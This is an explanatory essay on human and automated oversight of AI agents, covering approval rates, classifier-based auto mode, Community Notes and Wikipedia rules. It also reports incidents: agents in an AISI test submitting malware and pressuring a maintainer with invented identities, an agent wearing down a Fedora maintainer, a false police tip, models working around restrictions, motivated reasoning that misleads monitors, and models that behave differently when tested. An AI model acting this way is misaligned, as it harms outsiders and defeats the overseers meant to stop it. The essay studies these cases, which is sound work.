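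A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a rate of 93 per cent. Since then, users may have become more careless, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

Software that reviews an agent's actions also approves nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests, because most were harmless, but refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. The experiment with planted dangerous commands is therefore better evidence than a high approval rate that people approve by reflex.

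Users are much less compliant when the agent presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39 per cent of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they prefer a different design. Reviewing plans may still be a better use of human judgement than reviewing single commands. A user who cannot interpret a line of code can see from a plan that the agent would rebuild something she wanted left alone, though she still has to trust the agent to follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

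Many users have also arranged to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some kind of shell command, a typed instruction to the computer, run without approval. Anthropic adds that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules broad enough to have the same effect. About half of active users had therefore in effect switched off approval for shell commands if these percentages cover all active users, or about a quarter if they cover only those who had written rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off.

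### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic then changed Claude Code's default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Other companies have made similar changes. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that automated review is now the default for new users of Cursor's coding agent.

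In auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without review. For riskier ones, a classifier compares the proposed command with what the user asked for. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a command approved. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions herself.

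Trębacz and colleagues use 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI to illustrate how much this reduces the user's part. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no review. Under the old arrangement, the user would have received a request for each of the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found another way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

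Three requests are few enough for a user to read properly, but they all concern actions that the software has already blocked. If the software wrongly approves a dangerous action, the user gets no request and can stop it only if she is watching. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes mislead their reviewer into approving commands. They also warn that the reviewer offers no protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

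In tests Anthropic described before the change, its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. Software can only infer whether she meant that. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviewed every action carefully. But an average user may review far less carefully, and Anthropic has since improved the classifier.

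Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

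These percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose the two modes were equally safe, with 63 of 100,000 sessions in each causing serious harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions and enough harmless ones to make totals of 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3 per cent for manual approval and 2.4 per cent for auto mode. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so those who approved actions manually may have been working on more sensitive systems. The comparison shows that serious harm sometimes occurred under manual approval, but it does not show that auto mode halves the risk.

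The new default probably helps people who had already turned off most checks. It may not help careful reviewers, although they can switch back. In auto mode, the user still sets the task and decides whether to use the result. She can also reject a plan, interrupt the agent, name the systems it may trust and list actions that the classifier must never allow. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning. The engineers therefore control what enters the product, but they aren't there to stop an agent from deleting something overnight.

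### Bainbridge's ironies

People who have stopped doing a job themselves may find it harder to take over from a machine or to judge its work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. The operator typically has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

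An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. These skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may control it like a novice when she has to take over. She takes over only when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get that feel.

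Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Employers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine. Bainbridge concluded that the operator has "an impossible task" if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people. Nobody can check each decision as it happens, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

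She expected the problem to get worse from one generation to the next, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned the work by doing it and their successors would not have. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

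Only some of this applies to AI agents. A user can usually pause a coding agent while she reads, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying. An agent also tends to give its user too much information rather than too little, so the half-hour limit may not apply. The argument about skill applies more directly. A programmer who has written no code for two years may have to solve the problems that the agent could not.

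### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite an observational study suggesting that endoscopists, who look for disease inside the body with a camera, lost skill after working with AI. They also cite early research that found less brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Developers who supervised coding agents, they report, felt distant from the code they had to review and assumed it was correct if it passed automatic tests. Others have complained in blog posts and online forums that supervising an agent is dull.

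Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, while the slogan is about people who supervise it. The two groups overlap, but Mitchell and colleagues still have to infer that the same decline makes people worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Fatigue also differs from loss of skill, because a night's sleep might have helped the testers who caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session but won't help a programmer who has forgotten how databases work. Researchers could test the slogan directly by measuring how many planted errors the same programmers catch before and after a year of supervising agents.

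Their account of a feedback loop, which they call "potential", is more speculative. A tired overseer approves whatever sounds fluent and confident. If developers train the agent on her approvals as signs of success, it may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then examine its work even less. This could happen without any developer intending it, because approval would no longer be a good measure of correct work.

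Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, mostly drawn from research on other forms of automation.

| Remedy | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's | Physicians who did this in a trial did not resist bad advice any better |
| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents a finished unit of work for review as a whole | One bad change may go unnoticed among many good ones |
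| Monitoring of overseers | The employer checks whether review times fall as tasks become more complex | It is a form of workplace surveillance |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI | It takes up time that the agent was supposed to save |
| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks | The company needs more staff |
| Role design | The approver does not benefit from approving | The person using an agent usually wants the work finished |

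They also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with images of weapons. This would measure how often reviewers catch errors, which an approval rate does not show. If a clerk reviews 100 payments a day and one in 10,000 is a forgery, she will see two or three forgeries a year, too few to tell how well she spots them. Planting one a week would add about fifty a year. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer could reduce that risk by telling staff about the tests in advance and revealing each planted error afterwards.

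Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The Claude Code data partly support the objection, because experienced users have clearly changed how they supervise, but the data do not show whether these users now prevent more mistakes.

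Mitchell and colleagues reply to critics that better explanations and records help but are not enough to solve the problem. An explanation can be wrong or can entrench an overseer's mistaken idea, and no screen design will make someone alert after eight hours of approvals. They also say that nobody has demonstrated the alignment that others expect to make oversight unnecessary, and that training on human preferences may reward agents for pleasing inattentive people. They say less about replacing routine human approval with software, although they would use automatic checks to supplement it. If the software catches most dangerous commands, declining human attention matters less for routine work, but it still matters for the cases the software misses and for deciding what the software should block.

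### Handing over judgement in conversation

People also give up decisions to AI that cannot carry them out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really her own, or acting against her own values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

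| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word. Some later returned to say they regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Claude had made the decisions at their request, without pushing them to hand over the choice.

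The rates in the table measure only the potential for harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never tell Claude. The potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes from conversations that users chose to rate. The mix of people who give ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

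About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The low figure for software doesn't show that programmers keep their own judgement, because the researchers counted delegating a technical task as harmless. A programmer who accepted every line of code unread would normally not have raised that figure.

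They also deny that losing a skill is always disempowering. Someone who uses satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars and still get where she wants to go just as well. By their definition, the loss disempowers her if she needs the skill to see her situation accurately or to act on her values. Overseers often do need their skills for this. For example, a clerk who can no longer recognise a forged invoice has a less accurate view of what she is approving.

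Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than the average conversation. This supports the first step in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, since people sometimes reward an AI for taking over their judgement. The next step is less certain. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which answers people will like and then use to train an AI. For each of 360 invented conversations, they generated 32 answers and let the preference model choose. Its choices were about as likely as the other answers to take over the user's judgement, so the model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged handing over decisions. The researchers tested only chat replies, so an agent trained on its users' approvals might behave differently.

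## Deployed systems in which a crowd has the final say

A lone supervisor can approve an AI agent's mistake without anyone else noticing. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, many people have to agree before an AI's work appears. Volunteers in its Community Notes programme write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if its ratings are good enough. Since September 2025 AI programs have been able to write notes too, but only people can rate notes, so AI writers can't outvote people the way they could in a network that gave each agent a vote.

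### How X scores a note

Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main model X uses to predict each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the mean of all ratings, and i_u is higher for raters who tend to be generous. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. X infers these viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past, without asking about anyone's politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive and accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. The note's own term, i_n, measures the approval that remains. As of November 2026, the main model requires an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5, and a note must also pass some further checks.

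Suppose raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1, those on the right have a viewpoint of +1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for everyone. A hundred people rate each of two notes as either helpful or not helpful.

| | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | Overall | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note B, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on the right and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the left, which matches the ratings. Although more people liked note B, X would show only note A, because note A's support came from raters who usually disagree. Before 28 February 2022, X would have shown only note B. At that time, a note needed 84 per cent of its raters to find it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

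The model also reduces the score of a note with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that pull the score towards zero:

i_n = (score without the reduction) × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of real ratings. Note A's score falls from 0.5 to 0.46 with 100 ratings, but to 0.35 with 20. At that level of approval it needs 36 ratings before X will show it. In November 2025 X added a second model that can approve notes with fewer ratings, so the main formula no longer decides every case.

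A high score shows that people with different viewpoints found a note helpful, but the note may still be false. Notes rated helpful have proved accurate on at least one subject. A 2024 study of notes about Covid-19 vaccines found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, but this was before AI programs began to write notes.

### From a proposal to half of all shown notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed the present arrangement in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that people trust a note because of who evaluates it, not who drafts it, so AI could draft notes as long as people remained the only judges. Developers could also use people's ratings to train better AI writers.

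The share of notes written by AI then grew quickly. An early count by Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that AI wrote 13.9 per cent of the notes shown between September 2025 and March 2026. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes shown in the first three weeks of May.

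*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 one program, the Community Writer, was writing 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which runs the Community Writer. Indicator had described the AI writers as anonymous bots run by hobbyists and researchers, but the Community Writer uses several accounts, so some of the eight were probably the company's own.

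AI notes have done well with raters, but how well depends on the comparison. R Street Institute found that X showed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. However, AI writers choose among posts that users have already flagged, and these may be easier to correct. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes often arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, so the formula reduced their scores more. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters on the left, centre and right all tended to prefer the AI notes, though the preference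 was weakest on the right.

Notes that are written faster still have to wait for human ratings. The Community Writer submitted the first surviving note on 60 per cent of the posts where another writer also proposed one. But R Street Institute found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to receive a verdict and human notes took 6.3, an insignificant difference. Half of a post's reposts typically occur within about six hours, so many readers see a misleading post before any correction appears.

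Laprevotte found that X had shown only 91,670, or about 11 per cent, of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. Most of the others were still undecided. In R Street Institute's data, 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes were waiting for enough ratings or for support from raters with opposing views.

Miller and colleagues call AI writing "additive" because the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. But their figures suggest that AI may also have replaced some human writing. If X used to show 100 notes a day and now shows 186, and the Community Writer still produces 52 per cent of them, everyone else produces about 89. Some of those come from other AI programs, so people would write fewer than that. This estimate is rough, because the 52 per cent is for June and the increase runs to September.

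### Too many drafts, too few raters

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI could produce more drafts than people could rate. Under the scoring formula, note A scores 0.41 with 40 ratings and appears. If twice as many drafts competed for the same raters and note A got only 20 ratings, it would score 0.35 and not appear, even though raters' opinion of it was the same. Too many drafts would therefore be more likely to keep good notes from appearing than to let bad ones through.

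X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day according to its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500. The limits seem to have worked so far, since the Community Writer's notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings in June. R Street Institute also found that raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for every human one.

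The Community Writer also saves raters' time by discarding most of its drafts. In June it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest feed but submitted notes for 8,981 of them, and X showed notes on 946. After submission, another model predicts whether raters will approve a note and can delete it after as few as three ratings. People therefore have the final say only over drafts that software predicts they will approve. If the software learned that notes on some subject rarely succeed, it might stop submitting them, and the ratings would not show that they were missing.

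Human writers can fill such gaps. In June, 30 per cent of posts with a shown note had no AI proposal. But this safeguard depends on people continuing to write notes. In an article about the programme's decline during 2025, Indicator reported that the number of contributors writing notes each month had fallen by 8.4 per cent.

In February 2026 X tried giving people a larger part in the writing. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes "Collaborative Notes", which X's AI model, Grok, drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that the suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But X showed these notes at a lower rate than notes written by AI alone or by people alone. Many of them received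 no verdict because too few people took part.

### Notes written for approval

The Community Writer uses a version of Grok that the company trained on what people had previously found helpful. Li and colleagues had warned that an AI trained this way could learn to write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and wrong. Raters could then approve false notes despite doing their best to judge them.

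The ratings contain no clear sign of this yet. When raters mark an AI note as unhelpful, their most common reason, given in 50.6 per cent of these ratings, is that the post did not need a note. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. Raters complained of bias less often with AI notes than with human ones. But raters can only report errors they notice, and a skilfully written false note would earn praise for its sources and tone. To find out how common such notes are, independent experts would have to check a random sample of shown AI notes without seeing the ratings.

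Raters who consult an AI themselves would weaken the check further. X's formula discounts agreement between people with the same viewpoint, but not between people who asked the same AI. Suppose only 40 per cent of each camp would find a false note helpful on their own, giving it a score of 0.1. If 60 per cent of each camp instead asked Grok, which had written the note, and accepted its answer that the note was right, 76 per cent of each camp would rate the note helpful. With 100 ratings it would score 0.42, and X would show it as a note on which left and right agree. The public data include people's ratings but not how they reached them, so an outsider could not easily tell this from real agreement.

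Li and colleagues suggest that AI could help raters more safely if one program wrote the case against a note and another wrote the case for it. Such debates have produced modest gains in experiments, so raters would still need to open the cited source.

People can also rate dishonestly. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note refuting one of its posts. X had been showing the note, but it lost its helpful status about a day after the appeal, though the appeal may not have been the cause. Laprevotte's simulations suggest that blocking a note is much easier than promoting one. Under X's rules, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could get only 4.0 per cent of their targets shown.

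### Who can change the rules

Raters decide which notes appear, but X sets the rules for counting their ratings. It replaced majority rule in 2022, admitted AI writers in 2025 and added a second scoring model two months later. X's parent company now also runs the most prolific note writer. X could lower the 0.40 threshold or let AI programs rate notes at any time, without asking the raters.

X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, which restrains the company. Laprevotte, Bertani and colleagues, and the R Street Institute could all examine the system without X's permission. The Community Writer is also subject to the same quotas as its competitors. Publication helps outsiders notice a change and object to it, but doesn't give them the power to stop it.

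The 2022 change may also have influenced the raters. Bertani and colleagues found that contributors then divided less neatly into two opposing camps but rated each other's notes more harshly. The number of contributors was also growing, so the new formula may not be the cause. If it was, the company can influence how people judge as well as how much their judgements count.

### Wikipedia's rule against machine-written articles

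Wikipedia's volunteers have more power because they write most of the rules. Editors of the English-language edition propose a rule, argue about it in public and adopt it if they reach a rough consensus. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of being language-model output that nobody had checked. Such signs include references to publications that do not exist and phrases addressed to the person who requested the text.

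In March 2026 they went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one for a first translation if they know both languages well enough to check it. The rule includes a warning against punishing people for their style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. Other language editions set their own rules.

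X admits machine-written text and has people judge it, while English Wikipedia tries to exclude most of it. One reason is that an article takes longer to check than a note on X. A note has at most 280 characters and must cite a source, but an article may contain dozens of claims. If an article has 20 references and each takes three minutes to check, an editor needs an hour to review what a model wrote in a minute.

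Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff estimated in 2024 how much of this material was arriving. They set AI detectors to flag only 1 per cent of articles written before ChatGPT, and the detectors flagged more than 5 per cent of new English articles from August 2024. The English edition gains roughly 500 articles a day, so about 25 would be suspect. If each took an hour to check, that would be 25 hours of work every day. The estimate leaves out machine-written changes to existing articles and predates both rules.

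Wikipedia also requires less approval in advance. Newcomers usually have to submit a new article for review, but most changes to existing articles appear at once and stay until someone reverses them. Editors are therefore in the loop for some new articles and on the loop for most other changes. A note on X cannot appear unless people have examined it, but an invented reference in a little-read Wikipedia article may survive for years.

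The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, could in principle overrule the site's volunteer editors, but in June 2025 it paused a trial of AI-written article summaries after editors objected. The Foundation depends on these editors to maintain the encyclopedia, so they have bargaining power that X's human note writers may be losing.

### Two crowds and the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues proposed their conditions for effective oversight with individual overseers in mind. A crowd can meet these conditions even if most of its members do not, as long as enough members do and the procedure gives them influence.

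| Condition | Raters on X | Editors on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Strong over each note, weak over the rules | Strong over both text and rules, but often used only after publication |
| Epistemic access | Good for a short note with a source, poor for drafts that software discards | Good for the history of each page, poor for who or what wrote the text |
| Self-control | Volunteers can skip notes or stop when tired | The same, but a backlog builds up when they do |
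| Fitting intentions | Mixed, though the formula limits partisan voting | Mixed, though editors can challenge each other's reasons in public |

On X, the formula makes the system less dependent on contributors' good intentions, because a note needs support from both left and right even if partisans on each side are trying to win. However, new contributors earn the right to write notes by rating in line with the eventual consensus, which gives them a reason to predict other people's opinions rather than check the source.

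Community Notes comes close to giving people effective oversight of the notes that AI writers publish, provided that raters notice errors and do not all rely on the same AI. It is much weaker at ensuring that needed corrections appear. Bertani and colleagues point out that divisive posts seem less likely to get a note that both sides accept, so readers may go without a correction on the subjects where they most need one. English Wikipedia's editors have more control over their rules, but they have a harder time finding the text those rules apply to.

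### Why a note is easier to control than an agent

A rater can read a note and open its source in a minute or two, but an agent that reorganises a company's accounts may take hundreds of steps, each of which makes sense only in light of earlier ones. Notes are also public, so a specialist anywhere can spot a mistake, while an agent's records usually stay inside the company that uses it.

A mistaken note is fairly easy to reverse, because raters can remove it until its status locks, normally two weeks after it was written. Readers who have already seen it may remain misinformed, but no money has been spent or files deleted, as could happen with an agent's mistake. Until raters agree on a note, X shows the post without it. That delay can be harmful when a false rumour is spreading, but X keeps operating, whereas an agent that waits for approval leaves its owner's work unfinished.

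This kind of control also takes a lot of unpaid time. The R Street Institute assumes that each rating takes a minute and a half, so the 304 ratings behind each AI note shown take 7.6 hours. At that rate, a crowd would need 4,560 hours to approve every step of an agent's 600-step job. The crowd could more realistically vote on the limits within which the agent works, such as which accounts it may pay, because those change far less often than its actions.

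## Incidents and laws in which a person was meant to be the last check

The last check on an AI agent or other automated system is often one person and seldom a crowd, and lawmakers increasingly require such a person. Whether that person can prevent harm depends on what they know, how much time they have and whether they can stop the action. These conditions differed greatly in three incidents.

### The code a maintainer refused

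In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could solve hacking challenges in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes some agents acting against real people and organisations instead. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It then used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

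AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Mythos 5, took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
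| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures do not show how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, incorrect instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means, though agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. The nine runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

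The maintainer had help from a student. Reuters (2026) reported that Sinan Can Demir, who was studying computer science and looking for projects to improve his CV, noticed the proposed change and warned publicly that it contained malware. Two accounts run by the agent replied that he was wrong. Demir said their arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he then ran the code on an isolated system, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malware. Physicians in an experiment on heart sounds also seemed to doubt themselves when an AI disagreed with them, but they had no similar way to test their answer.

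The maintainer was in a strong position because the code could not enter the project until they accepted it. Doing nothing was enough to stop the attack. The agent pressed for a quick decision but could not impose a deadline. The maintainer also knew what to look for after Demir's warning. It is unclear whether they would have found the malware without that warning.

AISI's own staff were in a weaker position because, although they could end a run at any moment, they did not know for up to three days that they had reason to. The misconduct began on 25 July, and they learned of it on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. They then stopped every run within an hour.

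AISI concluded that some of the agents' attempts had nearly succeeded, and that alert people had stopped them where no technical safeguard reliably would have. But people who notice a problem can still give in. In a case described by It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, an agent submitted an incorrect fix to the program that installs the Fedora operating system. A maintainer objected and could have refused the fix, but the agent kept replying until the maintainer accepted it. The project's developers later reversed the fix, but a release had already included two related changes.

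### What the agent answered when asked

Perhaps an overseer could have discovered the danger by asking the agent about its plan. AISI's October analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested something close to this. The researchers started from a summary of the agent's progress just before it submitted the code, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it whether the attack would harm someone.

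With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every trial. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Several other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though the size of the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

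Asking the agent can therefore help an overseer who is able to stop it, since a truthful answer gives her a reason to do so, but asking is no substitute for stopping it. The answer may also be wrong. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, for instance because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

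They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favours models whose conclusions help them finish tasks. Their evidence for that cause is indirect, because they lacked details of the training. Whatever its cause, the pattern is a problem for monitoring. In a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that software reviewing the model's records afterwards would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. A human reviewer who relied on the same reasoning could make the same mistake.

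Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and two never did. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it received were fabricated, so it may behave differently on the real internet. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also recognised more often that someone was testing their conduct, so they may be no safer when they think nobody is testing them.

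When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task. This supports AISI's preference for technical barriers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered their design. These controls give AISI a chance to stop an agent before someone outside the institute has to.

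### A false tip to the police

Ten days before AISI discovered its incident, Anthropic had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form and indicated that it might know something about one of the cases.

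The police learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. This is not clear evidence that human review worked, because software could have applied the spam label.

Claude had submitted the form without waiting for anyone's approval, so nobody had a chance to stop the false report. The police had nearly twelve weeks to investigate it but no reason to think it came from a machine. If the tip had reached a detective, she could have checked it against the case file, but that would have taken time she needed for real leads. Anyone who receives submissions through a public form becomes an overseer of other people's AI systems without being told.

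At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In Zhu and Cai's terms, such a restriction can be in the model's instructions or in the harness around it. A restriction that is only in the instructions works only if the model follows them, which matters much less if the harness cannot submit a form until a person presses a button. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour it was reporting consisted of working around a restriction instead of stopping, and that it was changing its training to make this less likely.

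### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His main sources, six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said the system marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023. They said the army checked a sample of several hundred, found the system was right about 90 per cent of the time, and allowed officers to rely on it. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

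The officer could formally refuse a target. But officers said the army did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence, and twenty seconds would not have been enough to do so. The system reportedly misidentified some men because they shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone, and checking that the target was male could not detect those mistakes. At the reported error rate, an officer who reviewed fifty targets a day would see about five people the system had misidentified.

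The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own directives.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the army's records are secret and the officers may have described practice only in their own units. But the accounts of the human role conflict less than they first appear to, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The rules could require independent verification even if officers approved targets in twenty seconds, and the record would show an officer's approval whether or not the officer had verified the target. An investigator with access to the records could check how long each review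 lasted, which intelligence the officer opened and how many targets officers rejected.

### Rescues and failures that nobody counts

One incident can disprove a claim that something does not happen. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A single run showed that AISI could not rely on the training to prevent deception. Single cases also prove that a person with the power to stop a capable agent can succeed, as the maintainer did by refusing, or fail, as in the Fedora case.

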